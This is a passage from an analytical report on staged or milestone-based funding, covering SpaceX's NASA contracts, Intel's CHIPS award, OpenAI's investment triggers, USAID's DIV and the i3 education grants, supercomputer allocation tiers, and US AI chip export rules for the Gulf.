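Even if the saving was large, we can't tell from the comparison how much of it came from paying by milestone. SpaceX also had an unusual approach to engineering, faced competition from other firms and received a great deal of free advice. NASA's independent safety panel praised the programme but said fixed-price agreements alone did not explain its success, and also credited good management and well-qualified technical staff. A fair estimate of the method's cost should also include the $32.1 million paid to Rocketplane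 Kistler, since a funder that backs risky companies will lose money on some of them.

### Intel: from milestones to shares

Intel's subsidy began on similar terms. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department awarded the chipmaker up to $7.86 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. The department would pay as Intel reached construction and production milestones at its sites in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. By mid-2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion.

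In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the unpaid part of Intel's award into an investment. Under the terms Intel announced, the government would put in $8.9 billion, made up of the remaining $5.7 billion and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate programme to make chips for national security. In return it would get 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about 9.9% of the company. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

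Intel received the $5.7 billion within days. An amendment to the 2024 agreement removed the remaining project milestones but kept some restrictions, such as limits on spending the money on dividends and share buybacks. The government also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid. Secure Enclave remained closer to a staged scheme, with shares held in escrow until Intel received the matching payments.

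The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that taxpayers should own part of a company they were funding, instead of giving the money away. His argument is reasonable on the question of who profits if Intel recovers. Critics, including the Republican senator Rand Paul, saw the stake as a step towards socialism, and others feared political pressure on Intel's business decisions. Intel warned investors that the government's stake could harm its sales abroad.

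For anyone interested in staged release, losing the evidence mattered more. Intel had already postponed its first Ohio factory to 2030 or later, and under the old terms that kind of delay would also have delayed the money tied to the factory. As a shareholder, the government can gain or lose with the share price, but it has no payments left to withhold if the factory is delayed again. It also has a warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, which discourages a sale but doesn't ensure that Intel builds the factory.

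The government also had less choice than NASA did in 2007. Intel was the only American-owned company trying to make the most advanced processors, and it was short of cash. Withholding money until Intel built more factories could have left it less able to build them.

### OpenAI: commercial and legal triggers

OpenAI's funding rounds involve far more money, and their conditions have little to do with engineering. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, $10 billion first and up to $30 billion around the end of the year. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by 31 December.

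OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a business with a cap on investors' profits. The restructuring turned the business into a more conventional company with ordinary shares, still under the non-profit's control. OpenAI completed it in October 2025, and SoftBank finished paying in December. Lawyers could verify the milestone from the company's legal documents, and OpenAI had a strong reason to meet the deadline because the milestone was worth $20 billion to it.

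Safety affected the payment indirectly. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring, and before agreeing not to, they obtained commitments about the non-profit's control and the authority of its safety committee. But SoftBank's payment depended on the restructuring itself, so OpenAI could receive the money without showing that a model was safe or that the committee had ever used its authority.

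In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and adding the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. The announcement didn't name the conditions, but press reports said they could include a stock market flotation or the achievement of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Anyone can check whether a flotation has happened, but there is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence, so the two companies would need a definition and someone to apply it. If the reports are right, Amazon could also end up releasing money because OpenAI had reached the kind of capability that is supposed to prompt caution under OpenAI's own safety gates.

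## Grants that grow with the evidence

A funder can see whether a rocket engine fires, but needs a comparison group to tell whether a new teaching method raised test scores. Many funders therefore ask for a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people, schools or villages at random to receive the idea or go without it. Trials are too expensive to demand from someone who has only a prototype, so tiered-evidence funding offers small grants to try an idea, larger ones to test it rigorously, and the largest to spread it if it passes.

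The US Agency for International Development (USAID) began funding projects this way in 2010, through a unit called Development Innovation Ventures (DIV). Its founders wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they had combined staged finance from venture capital with randomised trials from development economics. In roughly its first decade, DIV received 11,762 applications and made 252 awards worth a total of $172 million, according to USAID (2022).

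### DIV's three stages

The ceilings for the first two stages below come from a USAID fact sheet (2024), and the rest from USAID's *FY2024 Development Innovation Ventures Annual Program Statement* (2023). The evidence requirements are those for ideas that a government or charity would eventually pay for.

| Stage | Ceiling | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1: pilot | $200,000 | A finished prototype and a credible argument that it would help people in poverty |
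| 2: test | $1.5 million | A successful pilot, plus either rigorous evidence of an effect or a plan to produce it |
| 3: expansion | Usually under $5 million, at most $15 million | Rigorous evidence of an effect, and a strong case that the idea would be cost-effective at scale |

A product that customers would pay for could qualify through sales instead of a trial. USAID reasoned that if poor families buy a solar power system at its full cost, they must value it at least that much, so nobody needs to prove that their children study longer in the evening. This reasoning fails for products that pollute, are addictive or sell on misleading claims, and USAID made exceptions for them. If customers would pay $7.50 towards a $10 device and the public would pay the rest, the applicant had to show at least $2.50 of public benefit.

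Applicants could enter at any stage if they met the conditions of the earlier ones. A good trial result made a grantee eligible for the next stage, but the grantee had to compete again with everyone else for the funding. If the result was bad, DIV didn't need a waiver or a refund, because it hadn't promised any further funding. Within a grant, DIV often paid by milestone, as NASA did.

### The return on the early grants

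Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-founded DIV, and three colleagues estimated what its first grants achieved. Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, sets out the method. DIV backed 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012, and nine of them reached more than a million people. The researchers had good enough data to put a dollar value on five of the nine. For each one they calculated:

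benefit credited to DIV = people reached × net benefit per person × DIV's share of the investment in the innovation

The five innovations produced $281 million in discounted benefits by 2019, while the whole portfolio cost $16 million, including administration. The portfolio therefore returned at least $17 in benefits per dollar spent, even if the other 36 innovations were worth nothing.

One of the five was affordable reading glasses. In a trial, they raised tea pickers' productivity by 22%, which the researchers halved to 11% to be cautious. The project distributed 6.8 million pairs, and DIV had supplied 5% of the investment, so its $430,000 was credited with $31.8 million. Another was stickers for Kenyan minibuses, which cut road accidents by 25%. DIV's $207,000 was credited with $2.6 million. Software for community health workers, digital attendance monitoring and water treatment dispensers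 must account for the remaining $247 million or so, almost 90% of the total. Duflo and Kremer (2023) point out that returns in venture capital are just as lopsided.

Only 6% of the credited benefits had to be real and due to DIV's money for DIV to break even, so the estimate has a good deal of room for error. But Kremer acknowledges in his slides that the method "does not get at counterfactual", meaning what would have happened without DIV. If another donor would have provided the 5% for the glasses, DIV's grant added little, however many people now wear them. Counting the other 36 projects as zero is cautious only if none of them did serious harm.

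Kremer discloses that he was DIV's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations. *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, from the Center for Global Development, gives his team's initial estimate as $5 per dollar. The DIV Fund, the programme's successor, now claims $39 as an "updated estimate". The Global Innovation Fund, a similar donor, applied the method to its own portfolio in *Social Rate of Return* (2023) and reported a lower bound of 5. These figures make it likely that the early portfolio was a good investment. They are much weaker evidence that staged funding was the reason, since nobody has compared DIV with a fund that chose equally good projects and gave each its full funding at once.

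There is some evidence that earlier testing helps a funder choose. According to the IMF's *Economics and Innovation* (2024), 63% of DIV's innovations that had already been through a randomised trial reached more than a million people, compared with 12% of the others. If these percentages describe the 41 early innovations, they are about five of eight and four of 33. The tested ideas were probably also older and better connected, so the trial may explain only part of the difference.

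DIV's own stages predicted success less well. Among the early awards, 17% at Stage 1 and 25% at Stage 2 went to innovations that reached more than a million people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Awards at both stages reached about eight people per dollar. The only Stage 3 award, $7.4 million for water dispensers, reached 2.2 million people, or 0.3 per dollar. But one award is weak evidence, and clean water may benefit each person more than a sticker on a bus does.

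### Closure and revival

DIV's budget was never secure. It stopped taking applications in 2017 because its funding was uncertain, and from 2018 it relied on money that Congress set aside each year. By 2021 that was $30 million, about a tenth of 1% of USAID's budget. The Center for Global Development noted that DIV had limited reach into the agency's country offices, which could have adopted what it had tested. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave DIV $45 million to move promising projects into other USAID programmes (Cheney, 2023, *How USAID’s Development Innovation Ventures plans to spend $45M*).

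Two years later the Trump administration dismantled USAID. Devex's *New fund revives USAID’s ‘discovery engine’ outside of government* reports that DIV closed in early 2025 after the administration ordered work to stop. By then it had supported more than 300 innovations in 54 countries. Its projects could no longer get more money from USAID, whatever their trials had found. This is an extreme case of the financing risk that start-ups face between rounds.

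Fortune (2026) reported that former leaders of the unit relaunched it in February 2026 as the DIV Fund, an independent non-profit with $48 million from two private donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $45 million of this, according to an excerpt in the DIV Fund's *One of America’s best foreign aid programs is back from the dead* (2026). The DIV Fund (2026) announced that the charity evaluator GiveWell has since committed $5 million for water quality projects. The Center for Global Development points to language in a State Department bill that suggests some lawmakers want a similar fund inside government again.

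The new fund is taking applications, but its larger grants have shrunk. The DIV Fund's *Request For Proposals* keeps the $200,000 ceiling for pilots and sets ceilings of $500,000 for Stage 2 and $1.5 million for Stage 3, a tenth of USAID's maximum. A grant of that size can help a government prepare to adopt a programme but can't pay to run it nationally.

It chooses grants by their expected social return, which depends partly on how much a grant would raise the chance of adoption. In its example, a programme costs $3 per person a year, brings $5 of benefit and could reach 100 million people, for a net gain of $200 million a year. A $1.5 million grant that raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point would be worth $2 million for every year the programme ran. Although a trial can estimate the benefit per person, estimating the change in the chance of adoption requires a judgement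 about politics.

### Innovation grants for American schools

The US Department of Education ran a much larger scheme, the Investing in Innovation Fund (i3), which awarded 172 grants worth $1.4 billion between 2010 and 2016. According to the Center for American Progress' *Lessons Learned From the Investing in Innovation Program* (2019), Development grants went to new or weakly tested ideas, Validation grants to ideas with some evidence behind them, and Scale-up grants to established ideas with strong evidence.

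i3 required every grantee to pay for an independent evaluation, whereas DIV let some projects evaluate themselves. Nearly all the evaluators registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide a bad result or search for a good one afterwards. *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 148 evaluations available by August 2021. It counted a strategy as successful if it had at least one statistically significant positive effect on students and no negative ones.

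| Tier | Prior evidence required | Grants awarded | Grants reviewed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | None of better student results | 115 | 99 | 15 (15%) |
| Validation | Some | 46 | 40 | 19 (48%) |
| Scale-up | Strong | 11 | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| All | | 172 | 148 | 39 (26%) |

Prior evidence clearly helped to predict success, though by less than it appears from the table. Almost all the evaluations that fell below the department's quality standards were of Development grants, and a strategy without a sound evaluation couldn't count as successful. Excluding those grants raises the Development success rate to a little over a fifth. Across all the properly evaluated grants, the most common finding was no detectable effect, and only a handful left students worse off, according to The Hechinger Report. Goodson told the publication that the low success rate for new ideas was "psychologically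 disappointing".

Still, the grants for new ideas were reasonable value for money. The average Development grant was about $3.4 million, compared with $18 million in the two higher tiers. Dividing by the success rates gives roughly $22 million per successful strategy in the lowest tier and $37 million in the upper two. Successes in the upper tiers were worth more because the larger grants served many more students, but the low cost of each Development grant made a 15% success rate tolerable.

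The results for the upper tiers are more troubling. These strategies had already worked somewhere, but about half produced no clear success when grantees tried them again on a larger scale. A funder who took the earlier evidence as proof and skipped the new evaluations would not have learned this.

Success at one tier made a grantee eligible for the next, as at DIV. Thirteen of the 34 successful Development and Validation grantees (38%) won a higher-tier grant from i3 or its successor, the Education Innovation and Research programme. That programme began making awards in 2017 and keeps the three tiers. It also encourages grantees in the lowest tier to adjust their strategy during the grant as data come in.

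### Small firms just above and below the line

Neither DIV nor i3 can show what would have happened to a winner without its grant. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, could estimate this for energy start-ups that applied for the US Department of Energy's research grants to small businesses. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and the budget determines how many receive grants. Firms just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, so Howell could estimate the effect of a grant by comparing them.

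Howell found that a first-phase grant, worth about $150,000, raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%. It also increased patenting and revenue, with larger effects for firms short of money. A second-phase grant, worth up to $1 million, had no clear effect on venture funding and only a small one on patents.

The first grant seems to work by paying for a prototype. Without one, investors can't tell whether the technology works, and few will pay to find out. Howell concluded that the award probably didn't work as a seal of approval. Once a firm has a working prototype, investors can judge it, and the most promising firms may no longer need the government. Many first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, so the applicants included fewer of the firms that private investors already wanted. The weak result for the second phase doesn't prove that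 the larger grants were wasted, because a firm with $1 million in hand may need less venture capital, and there are fewer second-phase applicants to study.

By Howell's figures, one second-phase grant costs as much as between six and seven first-phase grants. Each first-phase grant raises a firm's chance of getting venture capital by nine percentage points, so together they would lead to about 0.6 additional venture-backed firms. Her estimate comes from firms near the cutoff, which are the ones that would gain if the department lowered it, so it is a fair guide to the effect of a modest expansion of the first phase.

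The lesson doesn't transfer easily to a water programme or a reading scheme, which has no investors looking for a prototype to fund. *From Evidence to Impact*, by IPA, a non-profit that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes a "missing middle". Academics have good reasons to run the first trial, and governments and large donors like mature programmes, but few people want to pay for the slow work in between. A later, larger grant may add a lot at that stage.

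### From a trial to a national programme

Results tend to shrink after a successful trial even if the programme doesn't change. In an invented example, many reading programmes each raise scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and each is tested in a trial with a standard error of 0.08. An effect has to measure about 0.16 to be statistically significant, and 24% of the trials will reach that by luck. The average measured effect in those trials will be 0.20, twice the true effect. A funder who promotes only the programmes with significant results should expect repeat trials to find about half the original effect, and three-quarters of those repeat trials would not reach significance. This may explain part of the disappointing record of i3's upper tiers.

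The programme usually does change, however. *Scaling Pathways Pivoting to Impact* (2025), from CASE at Duke, warns that what works with ten units may work with 30, but that by 100 or 10,000 suppliers and competitors start to react. The staff also change, from a charity's hand-picked team to ordinary civil servants. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* follows an Indian method, Teaching at the Right Level, which groups children by what they can do instead of by age. The method had worked well when the charity Pratham ran it, but several attempts to bring it into government schools had no effect. Further trials led to two versions that did work there. DIV later funded the method's expansion in Zambia.

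The charity Evidence Action had a randomised trial, experience in Kenya and a successful pilot in one Ugandan district before it expanded its water dispensers across Uganda. Worsham, Fehrman and Clark (2017) report in *Evidence Action* that communities there still didn't take up the dispensers as the charity had hoped. Dispensers are also among the five innovations behind DIV's $17 estimate, so disappointing results in one country don't make an idea a failure, but they do mean that a funder should keep measuring after the last tranche begins. Even i3 did this imperfectly, as about two-thirds of its Scale-up grantees left a fairly large number of participating schools, teachers or students out of the evaluation, often without explaining why.

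Measuring results also takes longer than most funders stay in operation. IPA says that reaching meaningful scale often takes 10 to 20 years, while DIV's grants normally ran for no more than three. The Department of Education published its summary of the first 67 i3 evaluations in 2018, two years after i3 made its last award.

DIV generally rejected some kinds of project without a trial, including power plants, school buildings, basic research and planning tools whose benefits reach people only indirectly. Pritchett (2019) argues that this selection misses what matters most, because countries escape poverty through productive economies and capable states, with gains orders of magnitude larger than any well-tested programme can offer. He is probably right about the size of the gains. But a donor with $1.5 million has too little to build a capable state, though enough to find out whether a water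 dispenser works. The objection is stronger against a government that applies the same standard of evidence to its whole budget, since it would turn down a power grid because the grid couldn't be tested in a randomised trial.

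## Supercomputer time for researchers

Researchers who need more computing power than their university owns can apply to use publicly funded supercomputers for free. These machines link thousands of chips to work on one problem. Demand exceeds supply, so the bodies that allocate time give small amounts almost on request and ask for more evidence before giving large ones. They grant computing time rather than money to buy it, for climate models and molecular simulations as well as for AI.

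### ACCESS and its credits

ACCESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), allocates time on machines at universities and research centres. It gives out most of this time as credits, which researchers exchange for time on a machine of their choice. One credit buys roughly an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. The limits below come from its *Project Types*, and most of the evidence requirements come from its *Prepare Requests*.

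| Tier | Credit limit | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Short summary and CVs | Check of eligibility and of the machine's suitability |
| Discover | 1.5 million | The same, plus a one-page description | The same |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Three-page plan with an estimate of the compute needed | Expert panel |
| Maximize | None; awarded in machine time | Ten-page plan, performance tests, and an account of other computers the group can use | Expert panel, twice a year |

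In the first three tiers, ACCESS gives a group at most half its credits at the start. To get the rest, the group must send a progress report of up to three pages on what it has done, how it used the machines and how it will finish the project. ACCESS usually decides within two weeks. It sets no standard for the results, so a group whose experiments failed can still get the remaining credits if it explains what happened. This is reasonable for research, but it makes the report a weak check. The requirement probably stops few projects except those the researchers have already abandoned.

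Researchers can apply at any tier, though reviewers may send them to another one. The centre that runs the machine must also approve each exchange of credits, and it can refuse if the machine is unsuitable or too busy.

### One group's climb

Suppose a university group with an NSF grant wants to train AI models that predict floods from rainfall radar. It chooses DeltaAI, a machine in Illinois that has 152 nodes (servers) with four AI chips each, according to ACCESS's *DeltaAI*. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* says that Explore and Discover cover requests for fewer than 11,250 chip-hours. If that limit corresponds to Discover's 1.5 million credits, an hour on one chip uses about 133 credits. This figure is approximate because centres can change their exchange rates.

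The group starts with Explore and gets 200,000 credits, or 1,500 chip-hours, enough to run one node for about 16 days. It gets its code working, sends in a report, receives the same amount again and then moves up a tier.

ACCESS's rule for such moves is ambiguous about whether to halve or subtract first. It sets the first instalment at "half of the total amount for the new opportunity minus the amount consumed" in the lower tier. If ACCESS halved the new limit first, a group that had used all its Discover credits would begin Accelerate with nothing, so the table's figures are based on subtracting first.

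| Tranche (invented example) | What the group sends | Credits | DeltaAI chip-hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, first | Summary | 200,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Explore, second | Progress report | 200,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Discover, first | One-page description and progress so far | 550,000 | 4,125 | 7,125 |
| Discover, second | Progress report | 550,000 | 4,125 | 11,250 |
| Accelerate, first | Three-page plan and progress so far | 750,000 | 5,625 | 16,875 |
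| Accelerate, second | Progress report | 750,000 | 5,625 | 22,500 |

All six tranches together would occupy the whole of DeltaAI for only 37 hours. They also add up to the most credits ACCESS will give for a single grant over its lifetime, so the group's next step is Maximize. The group missed the application window that closed on 31 July 2026, but it can apply from 15 December, and a successful request would give it computing time from 1 April 2027.

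DeltaAI deducts time from an allocation for every chip a job reserves, whether or not the job uses it. If the group reserves a whole four-chip node for an hour but runs its program on one chip, it uses up four chip-hours. This gives researchers a reason to learn to use the machine well while their allocations are still small.

### What a scaling test shows

A Maximize proposal must include performance data, and ACCESS can reject it if they are missing. The central piece of evidence is usually a scaling test, in which a group runs the same job on more and more processors and records how much faster it finishes:

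speed-up on n nodes = time on one node ÷ time on n nodes

efficiency = speed-up ÷ n

In practice, doubling the number of nodes cuts a run's time by less than half, because some steps can't be split up and chips have to wait for data from one another. Suppose each of the flood group's runs contains four hours of work that can't be divided and 60 hours that can be divided evenly among nodes. Without the waiting, a run on n nodes would take 4 + 60/n hours.

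| Nodes | Hours per run | Speed-up | Efficiency | Chip-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.0 | 100% | 256 |
| 2 | 34 | 1.9 | 94% | 272 |
| 4 | 19 | 3.4 | 84% | 304 |
| 8 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 70% | 368 |
| 16 | 7.75 | 8.3 | 52% | 496 |

The group plans 200 runs. Using one node per run would take the fewest chip-hours, but DeltaAI limits jobs to 48 hours, so the group would have to stop each run partway and restart it. With two nodes per run, the group needs 54,400 chip-hours, about 1% of what the machine can supply in a year. With 16 nodes, it would need 99,200 chip-hours, and a reviewer might fairly ask why the group couldn't wait another day for each result.

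The group produces these timings itself, but it has little to gain from making its code look faster than it is, because it would then request too few chip-hours and run out. It has more reason to ask for unnecessary runs, so the reviewers also look for a justification of the number and size of the planned runs. They can't use a scaling test to judge that justification or to predict whether the flood forecasts will be good.

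### Reviewers and unused time

The panel consists of volunteer experts, mostly from universities and laboratories, who may not review requests from their own institution or from recent collaborators. If another funder's reviewers have already approved the research, the panel assesses only the methods, the plan and how efficiently the project would use the machine. Otherwise, it also assesses the scientific merit.

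The panel can recommend less time than a group asked for, or a shorter award that lets good work begin while the group answers questions. ACCESS says that most allocations are reduced or refused because the group justified the amount poorly, so the decision does depend on evidence. But even a strong proposal can be cut, because the panel ignores how much time is available. If its recommendations far exceed the supply, ACCESS reduces them by a formula that takes more from large allocations and favours NSF-funded projects. The flood group could pass every test and still get too little time to finish its 200 runs, so researchers face financing risk too.

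Unused computing time can't be saved for later, as unspent money can. Groups lose whatever remains at the end of an ACCESS allocation, and a group with a Maximize allocation that leaves a lot unused may get less next time. A group with staffing problems can ask for up to six more months, but the centre may reduce the group's balance in return. These rules free time for others, but they also give groups a reason to use their last hours on runs they don't much need.

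### EuroHPC's separate steps

In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers, which national centres run, and manages part of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts its share at 35% to 50%, depending on the class of machine.

A group can start with Benchmark Access, which provides up to three months for scaling tests, and then use the results in a proposal for a larger allocation (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Development Access, offered under a separate call, provides a small allocation for a year to write and improve code (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Applicants for either should be able to start within two to three weeks.

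Regular Access also lasts a year, but a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals on scientific and technical excellence (EuroHPC JU (2025)). Extreme Scale Access is for the largest projects, on machines such as LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany. According to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a decision takes up to four months for Regular Access and up to six for Extreme Scale. The University of Stuttgart tells its researchers that an Extreme Scale application needs a benchmark report with results that look positive.

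A 2024 questionnaire from CERN gave a rough idea of allocation sizes: up to 15,000 node-hours for development, up to 80,000 for regular access, and more for extreme scale. These figures aren't directly comparable with DeltaAI's chip-hours because one node usually holds several chips.

Each of these steps requires a new application. A good benchmark result only helps a group compete for the next allocation, as a good trial did for DIV's grantees. ACCESS instead sets a limit for a project and holds back half of it.

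#### Routes for AI projects

EuroHPC has faster routes for companies working on AI. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), small firms and newcomers get a small allocation for one to three months. Applicants don't compete for it, and EuroHPC checks only their eligibility and technical fit, which takes up to two working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 chip-hours over at most three months, with approval within four working days. That maximum is more than twice what the flood group received in six tranches, though the chips may differ.

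Companies that need more than 50,000 chip-hours can apply for Large Scale access, which lasts up to a year. According to slides from the ADR Association (2025), a separate industrial innovation group selects these projects, industry gets up to 30% of EuroHPC's time, and access is free for small AI firms, including start-ups.

Scientists, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects have their own AI route, with six-month allocations. EuroHPC JU (2025) says experts judge these proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation.

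### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource is a US effort to give researchers computing power, data and other tools for AI. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. In September 2026, NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations* still described it as a pilot and said that part of DeltaAI's time was set aside for it and that requests were reviewed continually. Reviews generally take less than a month, according to PSC's *Allocations*, and projects can ask for more computing time through the pilot's ticketing system. These procedures don't show whether the pilot holds back part of an allocation until a group reports progress. ACCESS's rule doesn't show this either, even for DeltaAI, because the pilot reviews its own requests.

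### Efficiency, merit and danger

ACCESS and EuroHPC ask about efficiency and scientific merit because their main problem is a shortage of computing time. If they wrongly approve a badly written program, the usual harm is that another group has to wait. A scaling test is good evidence of whether a program would waste computing time, and ACCESS can leave most of the judgement about the science to the funders who have already assessed it.

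The amounts are also small by the standards of frontier AI. The flood group's 22,500 chip-hours are less than a thousandth of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take. Even at full speed, all of DeltaAI would need more than five years for such a run. But limits on size are becoming less reassuring, because JUPITER has roughly 24,000 chips of the same generation as DeltaAI's and could in principle complete the run in about seven weeks if one project had the entire machine. Adapting an existing model for a harmful purpose also takes far less compute than training a new one, and could fit within a modest allocation.

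Metering doesn't help with this, because a chip-hour uses the same number of credits whatever the program does. None of the three criteria in EuroHPC's AI call for scientists tests whether a model could be dangerous, though the call says that it focuses on "ethical" AI. ACCESS's review criteria don't include such a test either.

Since NSF issued new security guidance in July 2025, ACCESS has required every user to belong to a known organisation and have a matching email address. Users may not have ties to state sponsors of terrorism or to organisations on several US government lists, including the Entity List used for export controls. ACCESS closes the accounts of users who have such ties, and project leaders must check the people they add. This screening may keep out some people who would misuse the machines, but it doesn't reveal what approved users are training.

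Researchers who use ACCESS must also be prepared to publish their work, and ACCESS does an extra check that companies' work will be open. EuroHPC likewise gives free computing time for open science, although its industrial AI routes have separate terms. Publication lets other scientists find mistakes and risks, but usually only after the group has used the compute. Publishing a dangerous model or method could also help others misuse it.

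## AI chip exports in batches and usage licences on the chip

Once a government approves an export of AI chips, the buyer takes the machines away and can run them for years. The government cannot then cut off access the way a supercomputer centre can close the account of a research group it has lost confidence in. The United States has still tried to release chips to other countries in stages. Its most detailed plan was a rule it published in January 2025 but never enforced.

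### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before the Biden administration left office. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, new exceptions, and a revised programme for approving data-centre operators. Close allies were largely exempt, while licences for China and other countries under US arms embargoes would probably be refused. Most of the world, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, faced ceilings, which a White House fact sheet expressed as numbers of advanced chips.

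| Buyer in a country with a ceiling | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Small customer | 1,700 chips without a licence, not counted towards the country's ceiling |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in one country | 50,000 chips |
| The same, if the government signed a security agreement with the US | 100,000 chips |
| Approved local data-centre operator | 320,000 chips over two years, in rising allocations |
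| Approved operator from the US or a close ally | 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country |

Approved operators had to report regularly to BIS. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that the rule also set new security requirements for storing the chips.

This was a loose kind of staged release. An operator's allocation rose on a schedule, without BIS first having to find that it had used its earlier chips well. But an operator that neglected its security or reporting duties could lose its approval and its next allocation. Those duties mainly concerned theft and diversion to embargoed countries, not what the operator's own models could do. The ceilings also limited a country's computing speed but not its total computation over time. Running at a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 50,000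 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations every 23 days.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some security duties for approved operators would not have begun until January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). No operator received an allocation under the rule, so nobody knows whether BIS would have checked the reports carefully or cut off an operator that failed.

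### Chips for the Gulf

In the same month, the Trump administration signed an AI agreement with the UAE, a preliminary deal for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, which announced its own plan with Nvidia. That plan was also for hundreds of thousands of chips, spread over five years and starting with 18,000, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

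The chips still needed export licences, and the UAE's took months. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had issued the first licences for Nvidia only after the UAE made firm plans to invest matching sums in the United States. If that is right, the department withheld chips over investment rather than security.

In November 2025 the department approved sales to Humain and to G42, the UAE's main AI company. Each could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or the equivalent, according to ServerNews's *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish the licences, so outsiders can't tell what would have led it to stop a shipment. A full batch of 35,000 chips running continuously could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, even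 at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which is slow for a GB300.

#### The published terms of July 2026

For the UAE, BIS largely replaced this arrangement with a public rule on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, receive advanced chips there without a licence. The rule sets no limit on quantity. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify automatically. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

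The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply again. This resembles a milestone with a sensible default, since the approval ends if BIS does nothing. But it depends on who owns the companies, not on how they have used or protected their chips. It also gives them a reason to buy as many chips as they can before the approval expires, because they can keep those already delivered.

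BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military support, its investment in the United States and its export control system. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, says Emirati officials renewed their lobbying after the war began and were received more warmly. So the UAE's earlier conduct did matter, though mostly its conduct as an ally. G42 had said in January that it expected its first advanced chips within months, so it had had them for at most about half a year when the limit ended, which was little time to learn whether G42's security worked.

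The UAE's promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure remains a political commitment. The UAE reaffirms it in BIS's press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), but the rule doesn't link the number of chips to the amount invested.

Critics see other motives. The UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, was among the investors who bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. When the rule came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren raised this purchase and reports that technology might reach China. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new regime leaves no room for debate within the administration, which used to argue over licences for companies such as G42. Those arguments were slow, but they gave officials a chance to hold back a batch.

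#### Saudi Arabia, inspections and secrecy

Saudi Arabia didn't get the same status and still needs licences. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more chips, with about 6,000 from late 2026 and about 21,000 of a newer type from mid-2027. The phases follow commercial and construction schedules, and the second still needs final agreements. The total is below the 35,000 approved in 2025, but that limit is measured in GB300 equivalents and the newer chips are faster, so Humain may need another approval. The Commerce Department could make that approval depend on how Humain handled the first chips, though it hasn't said it will.

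BIS is responsible for checking that chips stay where they should. It has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran doesn't necessarily show that it can keep a data centre secure. There is no public record of BIS withholding a Gulf batch because the buyer had misused an earlier one, but licence records are normally confidential, so this is weak evidence that every buyer behaved well.

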